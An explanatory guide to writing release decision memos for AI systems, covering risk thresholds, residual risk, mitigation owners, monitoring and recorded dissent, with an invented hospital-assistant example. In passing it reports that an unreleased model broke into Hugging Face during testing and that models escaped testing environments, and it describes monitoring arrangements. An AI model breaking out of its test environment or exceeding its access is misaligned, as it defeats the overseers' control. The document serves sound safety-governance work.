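# Decision memos for releasing AI systems: risk threshold, residual risk, owners and monitoring

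## What a release decision memo is

A release decision memo is a short document that an executive uses to decide whether an organisation may release an AI system, to whom, and on what conditions. People who know the system draft the memo, and the executive chooses one of five options and signs it: release the system, release it with conditions, release it to fewer people, delay the release, or refuse it. Organisations use different names for the memo, and some split its contents across several documents.

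A developer can combine these answers. OpenAI used three of them within a few weeks on GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. (A capability threshold is a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards.) OpenAI slowed down, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described a pause of about two weeks in training aimed at deployment and a hold on the largest training run. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold because, given suitable tools and access, it can discover new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them without step-by-step human direction.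 OpenAI therefore made stronger safeguards a condition of release. It also narrowed the audience for one ability. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported the same day that a broad release was coming, but that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full cyber power.

Refusals leave less of a public record, because an unreleased model has no launch announcement. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. A refusal here differs from a delay only in that a delay comes with a list of work that would reopen the question.

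### Why the decision needs its own document

Test results alone do not decide whether to release a system. When a system misses a release criterion, a test result it had to achieve before release, Amazon Web Services' *Address unmet release criteria* advises documenting the limitations and then having stakeholders reassess whether the business purpose still supports the release, given the remaining harms. Someone has to make that judgement, and others need to be able to find out who did. According to *Responsible AI by Design* (Rudzicz, 2025), an organisation where nobody can name one person responsible for a consequential decision has a governance process but no accountability.

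Governments ask for much the same. In *Statement 35*, the Australian Government asks agencies to include the rationale for deploying or updating an AI system in their change records. The *UK Public Sector · Reference Operating Model*, from the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), calls for a single senior responsible owner, a decision log, and a pack of evidence behind every assurance claim, so that the grounds are not kept "in one person's head".

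The reasons for a decision can also go out of date. When OpenAI accepts a risk under its governance framework, it records its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may stop holding. In 2026, one of the company's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Monitoring was not running on the model, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin reported. Although this failure happened before any release, release decisions rest on similar assumptions, which colleagues can challenge only if they can find them.

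### A hospital's assistant, and the basic terms

The example used from here on and all its figures are invented. A hospital network wants an AI assistant to answer patients' messages in 200,000 conversations a month. In about 1% of these, or 2,000, the patient describes emergency symptoms. The network worries that the assistant will fail to send such a patient to urgent care.

Because emergencies are rare, ordinary accuracy figures are close to useless. An assistant that handled every routine message perfectly but never sent anyone to urgent care would be right in 99% of conversations and still fail 2,000 patients a month.

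*Harm* means damage to people, property or society. The network counts one harm each time the assistant fails to send an emergency patient to urgent care, even if the patient recovers. It counts this way because staff can find the missed referral in the records but often cannot learn what happened to the patient afterwards. A *hazard* is anything that could cause harm. Here, the hazard is software that replies to patients directly and can mistake an emergency for a routine question.

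A *threat model* is an account of how the hazard leads to the harm. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines threat models in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as "the specific ways that models might pose threats". In the hospital's threat model, a patient might ask for a repeat prescription and mention in passing that her chest has felt tight since the morning. The assistant deals with the prescription but ignores the symptom, and she takes the friendly reply as a sign that nothing is wrong and stays at home. The term suggests an attacker, and threat models for the most capable AI models often include one, but this one does not.

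*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A *mitigation*, or safeguard, is any measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter that forwards every mention of chest pain to a nurse. *Inherent risk* is the risk without mitigations. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains given how well the mitigations work in practice. The filter, for example, doesn't reduce the risk on nights when no nurse is on duty.

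In a *staged release*, an organisation opens a system to a small group first and widens access as the results come in. OpenAI launched Astra this way. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, it promised access to a limited set of organisations on the first day and to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers over the following days. In Rudzicz's slower schedule for a made-up campus assistant, the system receives 10% of traffic, then half, then all of it, over two weeks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, counts gradual widening as a safeguard against malicious users and, with careful monitoring, as a way to check that safeguards work.

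Staged rollouts reveal rare harms slowly, though. At 10% of the hospital network's traffic, there would be about 200 emergencies a month, or fewer than 50 a week. A two-week rollout copied from the campus plan would end before the staff had seen many of the cases they most needed to see.

### The documents around the memo

By the time an executive has to decide whether to release an AI system, the organisation usually has many documents about it. Five kinds are easy to mistake for the release decision.

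| Document | Question it answers | Why it does not decide a release |
|---|---|---|
| System card | What did the developer find when it tested the model? | The developer wrote it for all users at once, without any one customer's purpose or limits in mind |
| Impact assessment | Whom could the system affect, and how badly? | Its result sets how much checking the system needs |
| Risk register | Which risks are we tracking, and who looks after each? | It is a running list, and a list contains no overall verdict |
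| Safety case | Why should anyone believe the system is safe enough? | It is an argument about safety, without the benefits, the alternatives or a signature |
| Standing safety framework | What rules apply to all our releases? | The company wrote it in advance, so someone still has to apply it to this system |

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which federal bodies complete for automated decision systems, sets requirements for a release but doesn't decide whether it should happen. As Rudzicz summarises the rules, the assessment places a system on one of four impact levels. From level 2 upwards, the body needs at least one expert peer reviewer (two at level 4) and must publish the review, or a summary of it, before the system goes live. A level 4 system may still be released, and a level 1 rating doesn't mean that releasing the system is a good idea.

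The document most similar to a release decision memo is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Anthropic once nearly combined the two. Under an older version of its policy, quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff compiled a Capability Report that made an affirmative case that a model was still well short of the relevant thresholds. That argument alone would have been a safety case, but the report also included recommendations on deployment and went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy.

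Anthropic has since moved to Risk Reports, which analyse the residual risk of its models and explain whether the benefits justify it. These reports cover most of what an executive would want to know, but Anthropic publishes them every three to six months rather than for each launch. It adds a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Someone still has to decide whether to go ahead with a launch that falls between reports and doesn't trigger this analysis.

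Standing frameworks have more to do with release than any of the others, because companies write their stopping rules into them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research group that evaluates AI models, lists shared features including conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations, oversight arrangements and a procedure for updates. Companies update these frameworks often. Anthropic (2026) records four versions of its policy between 24 February and 26 May 2026, and a fifth took effect on 8 July. The May version changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI announced a rewrite of the *Preparedness Framework* two weeks before it declared Astra its first Critical model. If a memo cites "the policy" without a version number, a later reader therefore has to guess which rule the executive applied.

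Even a settled framework leaves room for judgement. OpenAI, for example, decides that a model has reached a threshold based partly on test scores and partly on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

### Trying to decide from a system card

Suppose the hospital network builds its assistant on Astra, and an executive proposes to skip the memo because OpenAI has already published a thorough safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Its health chapter reports results on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle health conversations, and on simulated mental health conversations.

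When a card gives a health score but no threshold for it, the executive cannot tell whether the score is good enough, because that depends on the use. A score that is adequate for an app that explains medical vocabulary might be far too low for a service that 2,000 people with emergency symptoms write to every month. She also cannot work out from a general health score what share of those 2,000 people the assistant would miss, because that depends on her patients, how they write, and the safeguards her staff put around the model.

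Using the developer's thresholds would not help her. Those in OpenAI's framework cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The newer governance framework adds other dangers, and the severe harms it covers include a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. The hospital's failures would happen one patient at a time, in separate conversations, so even many of them might never amount to an incident of that kind. OpenAI decided only whether to release a model to the world, so the network still has to decide whether to put an assistant in front of its patients.

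On 22 September, nineteen days after the date on the card, OpenAI (2026) corrected Astra's HealthBench values because the earlier evaluations had been misconfigured. A hospital that had copied the first figures into its files would have had the wrong numbers. Its staff would need a written threshold to tell whether the correction mattered, and with one they could check within minutes.

### Who handles the memo

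A memo goes from the people who draft it to people who challenge it, then to someone who decides, and finally to those who receive the record. Anthropic's policy for its Risk Reports gives the fullest published description of this process, which would work just as well for a memo on a single release. Subject experts assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to do the same. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to approve any deployment plans that follow from it. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

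Directors who receive only the final report see a settled conclusion, so sending them the feedback as well is a good rule. They can then see what the company's own experts were unsure about.

When Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a release adds little to the danger other developers' systems already pose, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. This extra check is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument attractive.

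At OpenAI, the challenger is a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders. The group reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its advice can range from approving deployment to asking for more evaluation or stronger protections. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to accept the residual risk and deploy the model. The board can reverse that decision.

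The weak point is the group's independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms, picks the chair, and may decide without the group's participation. This arrangement keeps responsibility in one place, which counts in its favour under Rudzicz's check, but it also makes the members depend on the person they are supposed to challenge for their seats.

Few hospitals have a safety advisory group, and most AI systems do not need the chief executive's attention. The British model handles this by sorting systems into four risk tiers, which determine how senior the person who signs must be. CDDO puts searches of non-personal content and low-stakes summaries in the lowest tier. An assistant that people may tell about a heart attack before they tell anyone else belongs in a higher one.

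The hospital can organize the checking around the three lines that Rudzicz describes: the team that runs the system owns the risk, a risk or compliance function challenges the team's decisions, and internal audit verifies the evidence. So the assistant's team drafts the memo, clinicians and risk staff who did not build the assistant look for flaws in its argument, and one executive signs it. The record goes to the board and to the people who will monitor the assistant once patients are using it, because they have to follow any conditions in the memo.

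## What the memo has to contain

AI developers and governments have already set requirements for what to write down before a risky system goes ahead. Together, these requirements cover nearly everything a release decision memo needs, though no single standard prescribes its contents.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, lists the contents of the company's Risk Reports. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group receives a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff write a Model Report to meet legal requirements. When it published the governance framework in May, OpenAI (2026) explained that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation and that the new document applied parts of it to the laws of California and the European Union.

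Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, but most of its text was written in 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anyone borrowing from the framework should copy its questions but not its thresholds, because it is being rewritten.

The government texts differ in how binding they are. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter asks for a Model Report on each of the most capable models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-37 (second revision, 2018), a procedure for authorising government computer systems, and the AI Risk Management Framework (2023), which is voluntary guidance for any organisation. Memorandum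 M-25-21 (2025), from the White House budget office, binds federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

### Describing the system and its possible harms

An executive first needs to know exactly what she is approving. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, decides on approval by assessing the residual risk of releasing a particular candidate version of its software (Favarò et al., *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, 2025). By that standard, a memo about "the patient assistant" would be too vague, because a supplier can replace the underlying model while the product keeps its name.

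The memo also has to state how the system will be used, because that can change while the version number stays the same. OpenAI applies the *Preparedness Framework* again to an unchanged model when the conditions of its use change so much that the existing reports no longer fit, for example when customers gain the ability to train it further. Similarly, if the network approved the hospital's assistant to answer questions and later let it cancel appointments, the signed memo would no longer describe the system in use.

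The memo also has to explain what the system is for and what benefit it is expected to bring. Under M-25-21, an agency's impact assessment covers the AI's purpose, expected benefit and costs. Anthropic's Risk Reports also weigh benefits, but OpenAI's Safeguards Report doesn't include them. That makes sense for a document about safeguards, but an executive who read only that report couldn't weigh the risk against the benefit.

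Anthropic requires its staff to record both their threat models and the criteria they used to choose them, so readers can look for harms that the criteria left out. If the hospital's team listed every mistake that nurses had made on its telephone advice line, the list would still omit failures that only software can have, such as an update that makes the assistant worse for every patient overnight.

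In OpenAI's Safeguards Report, staff identify the ways severe harm could occur in the planned deployment and match each one to the safeguards against it. This makes it easy to notice a harm that has no safeguard.

The memo has to include test results with comments from the people who ran the tests. OpenAI's Capabilities Report combines scores from automated tests with any observations that should affect how readers interpret them. The company decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a capability threshold. If the scores are inconclusive, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI also treats any one-off measurement of a frontier model's abilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get better results from a model after its release.

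In the hospital's case, a useful comment might be that clinicians wrote all the test messages. A clinician inventing an emergency will probably put the important symptom in the first line. Many patients won't, so the assistant could do worse with them than it did on the test.

### Setting a limit and estimating what remains

The frontier documents give limited help with risk thresholds because developers mostly write down capability thresholds. These define when staff should strengthen safeguards, but not how much harm is acceptable afterwards. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for strong arguments that a model is safe.

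OpenAI's governance framework covers four kinds of severe risk. It has three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers mostly exploratory. It has no worked-out tiers for the fourth risk, harmful manipulation, such as covert campaigns to influence an election. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with many of these risks better than testing beforehand.

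The government texts do not give a number either. In its AI framework, NIST asks organisations to decide and document how much risk they will tolerate, but deliberately leaves the level to them. M-25-21 prescribes practices without setting a level of acceptable harm. The hospital therefore has to set its own risk threshold and put it in the memo.

The same documents are much more useful on residual risk. For each threat model, Anthropic analyses the absolute risk that remains after its mitigations, then assesses the overall risk. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the danger from other developers' systems.

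If Anthropic concludes that the industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly on the basis of a comparison with competitors, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and set out any benefits of continuing. It must report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Hospital staff could similarly point out that patients already ask public chatbots about chest pain. They may be right, but the memo should still estimate how many emergencies the hospital's own assistant will miss. The comparison can accompany that estimate but should not replace it.

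Any estimate of residual risk depends on how well the safeguards work. When OpenAI selects a safeguard, staff choose how to measure it and what result would be good enough. The Safeguards Report then covers each safeguard's effectiveness, the residual risk, and any notable limitations in the information. This is much more useful to an executive than a bare list of safeguards. If she reads only "We forward messages about chest pain to a nurse," she can't tell how many of those messages the filter misses.

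The EU's code also requires a safety margin. In the Model Report, a developer has to justify why the risks are acceptable and describe the margins it has allowed. For example, OpenAI's governance framework says the company has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that they had.

### Names and unfinished work

The US authorisation package under SP 800-37 is the most practical of these documents, because officials assemble it to get a decision. It contains the system's security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports, and a "plan of action and milestones", usually with an executive summary. The plan of action lists the weaknesses that staff still have to correct, the resources they need, and the target completion dates.

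This plan is worth copying because few systems are finished when they go live, and an executive should be able to tell which weaknesses someone has promised to fix by a set date and which the organisation intends to accept.

A senior official, who may not delegate accepting the risk, then issues a decision with terms and conditions. The authorisation either ends on a set date or continues for as long as regular monitoring supports it. M-25-21 also calls for the person who accepts the risk to sign the impact assessment itself.

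The AI developers are less specific about which people are responsible. Anthropic identifies two officeholders who approve a Risk Report, but its list of the report's contents does not include an owner for each mitigation. OpenAI's governance framework makes two companies responsible for compliance, OpenAI OpCo in the United States and OpenAI Ireland in the EU. This establishes which company answers to a regulator, but not which person an engineer should contact when a filter stops working. Both developers may well keep more detailed lists internally, but a hospital copying their published documents would need to add a named owner for each mitigation.

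### Monitoring and another look

Anthropic's Risk Reports have to include plans for monitoring and reducing the risks over time. The next report must describe any notable departures from the practices in the previous one and how they affected the overall risk. Anthropic also discusses whether its decisions to use certain powerful models internally between reports still look reasonable, given what it has learned since. A hospital could adopt this habit with little extra work by starting its second memo on a system with a check of the claims in the first.

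OpenAI states more explicitly when it will reopen a Model Report under EU law. It updates the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting the risks. Examples are further training that changes what the model can do, a riskier use of the model, and a serious incident. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether an update is due. It can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

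These conditions follow the EU's code, which requires a developer to describe the foreseeable circumstances in which its justification would no longer hold. They are sensible, but people can argue at length over whether something has been "materially" undermined. The hospital can count its missed referrals, so its memo can state how many would lead it to reconsider the decision.

A monitoring entry should also state the system's coverage, speed and cost. Constantin, for example, said that one of OpenAI's newer systems aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, adds roughly 20% to the computing load, and has covered all of Astra's work with tools since 7 August. With these details, an executive can ask whether 30 minutes is fast enough and who will respond to the alert. She can also see how much her colleagues would save by switching the monitoring off, which is useful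 to know before a tight budget year.

### Recording disagreement

Months before OpenAI's models escaped from their testing environments, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not doing enough about security. Executives told them the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

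If the tests had required a memo with a paragraph on unresolved objections, an executive would have had to sign her name under the warning and give a reason for going ahead, although a memo cannot make anyone take a warning seriously.

Most of the documents have no such paragraph. Under M-25-21, the impact assessment includes the results of an independent review, and EU Model Reports include reports from outside evaluators. When Anthropic commissions a full external review of a Risk Report, it goes further and asks the reviewers to publish whether they disagree with any of the report's key claims, and why. It has to commission this review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

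Anthropic also lets staff report possible breaches of its policy, anonymously if they wish, and updates its board on these reports every quarter. This channel is valuable, but it isn't designed for an employee who thinks that a release is dangerous even though it follows every rule.

The most detailed model for recording dissent comes from rules about training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that teams complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, after a team writes its safety case, a colleague from outside the team writes a dissent report on any weaknesses in the argument, with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to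 respond before senior leaders review the case.

OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work, but the procedure would transfer easily to releases. The independent estimate is especially useful because an executive who sees two very different figures for the same risk will want to know why they differ.

Assigning a critic could become a formality, though, if the same person writes a polite objection to every launch. Nobody had assigned the two OpenAI employees the role of critic. A memo should therefore have room for objections from anyone who worked on the system, whether or not anyone asked for them.

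### How the requirements compare

In this table, a job title counts as a name because someone can look up who holds the job. Waymo's guidelines are not in the table because they are about a whole approval process for vehicles.

| Document | Threshold | Residual risk | Named owner | Named acceptor | Monitoring | Conditions for review | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Capability thresholds | Yes, for each threat and overall | No | Yes, two officeholders | Yes | Every 3–6 months, and for much more capable models | In external reviews |
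| OpenAI's Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Capability thresholds, and a pass mark for each safeguard | Yes | No | Yes, the chief executive or a designee | As one possible safeguard | Changes that make the reports inapplicable | No |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Capability tiers for three of four risks | Yes | Companies only | Left to the *Preparedness Framework* | Yes | Yes, with a six-monthly check | No |
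| EU Model Report | Safety margins; the criteria are in the developer's framework | Yes | Left to the developer's framework | Describes how the developer decided | Separate duty | Yes | Outside evaluators' reports |
| NIST SP 800-37 package | The organisation's own | Yes | Yes, for the system | Yes | Yes | End date or continuous review | No |
| NIST AI framework | The organisation's own | Yes | Roles only | Leadership in general | Yes | Yes | No |
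| M-25-21 | No | As potential impacts | No | Yes, by signature | Yes | Yes, a schedule | Independent review |

Nearly all the documents call for an account of the remaining risk, monitoring, and a way to reopen the release decision. These three items recur across different traditions in computer security, AI development and public administration, which is a good reason to treat them as compulsory.

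The EU entries are short because the code leaves much of the detail to the standing framework that each developer has to write. METR (2025) published a template for such a framework, with separate headings for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the effectiveness of mitigations, and monitoring after launch. A hospital without a standing framework would have to put the essentials in the memo.

The owner and dissent columns have the most gaps. SP 800-37 covers owners best, but the owner of a whole system may not know that one filter in it has failed. Several documents provide for an independent opinion, but they rarely require a record of a colleague's objection and the response to it.

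Both gaps are understandable. A framework that has to last for years can't name people who will change jobs, and a company is reluctant to publicise its internal arguments in a published report. Neither reason applies to an internal memo about one release, because it describes a particular system at a particular time and its readers work for the organisation.

Most entries in the threshold column are capability thresholds or instructions to set a limit somewhere else. None of these documents would give the hospital a limit on missed emergencies.

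### A minimal list of contents

Each of these items answers a question that an executive could not answer without it.

1. The decision requested, with the exact version of the system, its users, its setting and the recommended option. What am I allowing, and what would count as a different system?
2. The expected benefit and the realistic alternatives, including delay and a smaller release. Why should we take any risk at all? For the hospital, one alternative is to let the assistant draft replies that a nurse checks.
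3. The main threat models, with the criteria for choosing them. What could go wrong, and what might nobody have looked for?
4. The risk threshold and where it comes from, including the version of any policy. How much harm is too much?
5. The residual risk, with the evidence behind it and its most important weaknesses. How much harm should I expect, and how wrong could that estimate be?
6. The mitigations, each with a test result and an owner. What is keeping the risk this low, and whom do I call when it stops working?
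7. The conditions of release and the unfinished work, with dates. What must people do before launch, and what have they promised to do afterwards?
8. The monitoring, and the triggers and date for another decision. How would we find out that we were wrong, and what would happen then?
9. Any unresolved objections, with the team's reply. Which well-informed colleague thinks I should not sign this, and why?
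10. The name and signature of the risk acceptor, with the date. Who decided?

A memo could cover several of these items in a sentence each. The hospital would probably need to give residual risk the most space, because that estimate depends on test messages, patients' habits and a filter that needs staff. A team releasing a tool that summarises meeting notes might fit the whole list on one page.

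Merging some of the memo's items can hide information from the executive. If the team combines the threshold and the residual risk in one sentence, such as "the risk is within acceptable limits", she can't see how close the two figures are. If it combines mitigations with unfinished work, she may think a safeguard is in place when nobody has built it yet.

### What belongs in an appendix

The appendix holds what a specialist needs to check the memo: full test results, the test messages and how staff chose them, calculations, the developer's system card, the impact assessment, and detailed monitoring instructions. Minor risks can go there too, if the memo states how many there are and who judged them minor. Long objections can also go in the appendix, but the memo should summarise each one in words the objector accepts, so that the people being criticised don't decide how the objection is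 described.

Some of this material will be confidential, such as a description of how to get past the hospital's safeguards. When Anthropic removes something from the public version of a Risk Report, it says so and aims to give a brief reason. A memo can do the same for a restricted appendix, so that readers know something is missing.

Anthropic considers a report significantly redacted if readers of only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. This is also a good test for the hospital's memo. If the executive can't decide whether she agrees with the recommendation without opening the appendix, the team has put something there that belongs in the main memo.

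## How to state a risk threshold

A risk threshold is the level of expected harm above which an organisation may not release a system or keep it in use. Other industries often state theirs as a number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

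The hospital network has no such number to copy for missed emergencies and has to write its own.

### Appetite, capability and test results

*Risk appetite* is the amount of risk an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. The network's board might accept some risk to the launch date but very little to patients' safety. That is useful guidance, but it is too general to determine whether the assistant passes a test. Some standards for business risk call the threshold itself "risk appetite", so a memo that uses the term should define it.

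A *capability threshold* concerns what a model can do. Whether harm follows also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well prepared everyone else is. Capability thresholds are easy to confuse with risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues note that in 2023 OpenAI called its limits "risk thresholds" although it had defined them by its models' capabilities.

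A *release criterion* is the test result a system must achieve before release. For the hospital, it would be a maximum number of misses on a fixed set of test messages. The assistant could meet this criterion and still exceed the risk threshold if the test messages were easier than the ones patients write.

Organisations also track key risk indicators, which are measures that tend to move with a risk, and key control indicators, which show whether the safeguards are working. In the hospital, the number of messages that mention chest pain is a risk indicator, and the share of them that a nurse reads within ten minutes is a control indicator. The two are most useful together, with a rule that the share read within ten minutes must not fall when the number of messages rises.

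Frontier developers publish measures of both kinds but do not always set a level for them. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in company tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate is a control indicator, but *Path to Astra* gives no minimum the model had to reach.

### Rewriting "acceptably low"

Suppose the network's first draft reads, "Harm from the assistant must be acceptably low." People who would accept very different amounts of harm could all sign this. A usable version must specify the harm, the quantity, the people exposed, the period, the standard of evidence, and the consequence of crossing the limit.

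The team starts by naming the harm. "The assistant must rarely fail to send a patient with emergency symptoms to urgent care" is a good start because two people can read a conversation and usually agree on whether the harm happened. If the assistant tells a patient to go to the emergency department and she stays at home, it has not failed. Some cases will still be borderline, such as when the assistant puts that advice below four paragraphs about her prescription. Clinicians should agree on a rule for whether that counts as a failure before they see any results.

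Frontier developers need similar rules about causation. One option that Koessler and colleagues describe is to count only direct effects. An attack carried out with a model's help would then count, but the losses of a worker the model replaced would not.

The next part is the quantity, say 0.5%, which means little until the team names the people exposed. A limit of 0.5% of *all* conversations would let the assistant miss 1,000 emergencies a month, half of the total. The network therefore sets the limit at 0.5% of *emergency* conversations, or ten a month.

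A team can also loosen a limit by accident when it divides a harm into kinds. If the network allowed ten missed heart attacks, ten missed strokes and ten other missed emergencies, it would triple the total allowed. American rocket launches used to have three separate limits of 30 in a million, for debris, toxic releases and blast. When regulators merged them, they set the combined limit at 100 in a million, roughly the sum of the three.

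The period matters because a system can fail badly for a day and still meet a yearly limit. The network expects 24,000 emergencies a year, so a yearly limit of 0.5% would allow 120 misses. If a faulty update made the assistant miss every emergency for a day, it would miss about 66 patients and could still finish the year within its limit. That failure would exceed a monthly limit of ten misses. But monthly counts also vary by chance, which the people who monitor the assistant will have to allow for.

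The standard of evidence determines who has the burden of proof. Without one, a team with few test results could argue that nobody has shown the assistant to be unsafe. The network requires the team to show, at 95% confidence, that the true rate of missed emergencies is at most 0.5%. A good score on a small test is not enough to show this. If an assistant missed 2 of 500 test emergencies, its measured rate would be 0.4%, but its true rate could still be above 1%.

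The last part is the consequence of crossing the limit. It could be a refusal to release the system, or the company could have to notify its board, get a regulator's permission, or run more tests. These milder consequences suit a limit that depends on rough estimates. The hospital can count its missed referrals, so a firm rule is reasonable, and it will also be harder to argue around when the launch date is close.

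The finished threshold reads:

> Each month, the assistant may miss at most 0.5% of conversations in which a patient describes emergency symptoms. The network will not release the assistant unless the team shows at 95% confidence that it meets this limit.

The network still has to justify the figure of 0.5%, because careful wording can't do that.

### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

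Frontier developers can't count biological attacks the way a hospital counts missed referrals. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They recommend this because developers can test what a model can do much more reliably than they can estimate the harm it will cause. But a capability threshold alone doesn't specify how much harm it is supposed to prevent.

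In this method, a developer sets a risk threshold, models how an ability could lead to harm, and then works out which level of ability would push the risk over the threshold.

This example uses invented numbers to show how a developer might derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. Suppose the developer will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model makes possible a mass-casualty attack that would not otherwise have happened. If experts expect ten groups a year to try, the model can add at most about 1 in 100,000 to each group's chance of success. The developer then sets the capability threshold at an ability that would help a group more than that, such as correcting the mistakes beginners make in a laboratory.

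The example also shows why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. If 100 groups try instead of ten, the permissible help falls to one in a million, and nobody has a good estimate of the number of groups. Companies know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence about attackers. A developer that wants to release its model also has an incentive to underestimate the risk. One remedy is to ask different experts about different stages of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single person controls the estimate.

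Estimating how likely harm is remains worthwhile. In 2024, companies mostly considered whether a model's ability *could* lead to large-scale harm and neglected how likely this was. That can make a threshold too strict, for example when the people who would misuse a model have no access to it. It can also lead a company to tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without deciding to.

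Under this approach, a developer may keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too loose, if the benefits are large or the estimates look unreliable. That is reasonable given the uncertainty, but a company in a hurry to release could use the same reasoning to justify a loose threshold. If an executive overrides an estimate, the memo should record both the estimate and the reason for overriding it.

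### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI wrote the *Preparedness Framework* to prevent "severe harm", by which it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. A High capability significantly increases existing ways of causing such harm. A Critical capability brings a meaningful risk of a new way that has no ready precedent. In slightly shortened form, the levels are:

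| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown security holes in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
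| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every researcher at OpenAI a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Most of the quantities are missing from the risk thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on that text, points out that the High level for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a million people have the basic training, that range runs from 100 potential attackers to a million.

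OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity depends on the word "many". The OpenAI system card reports that when the company's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, it broke through the defences of both. Irregular, an outside security lab, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware but never defeat a fully hardened target. OpenAI took the cautious reading and decided that Astra was Critical, but an executive who wanted an earlier launch could have argued that two systems are not "many".

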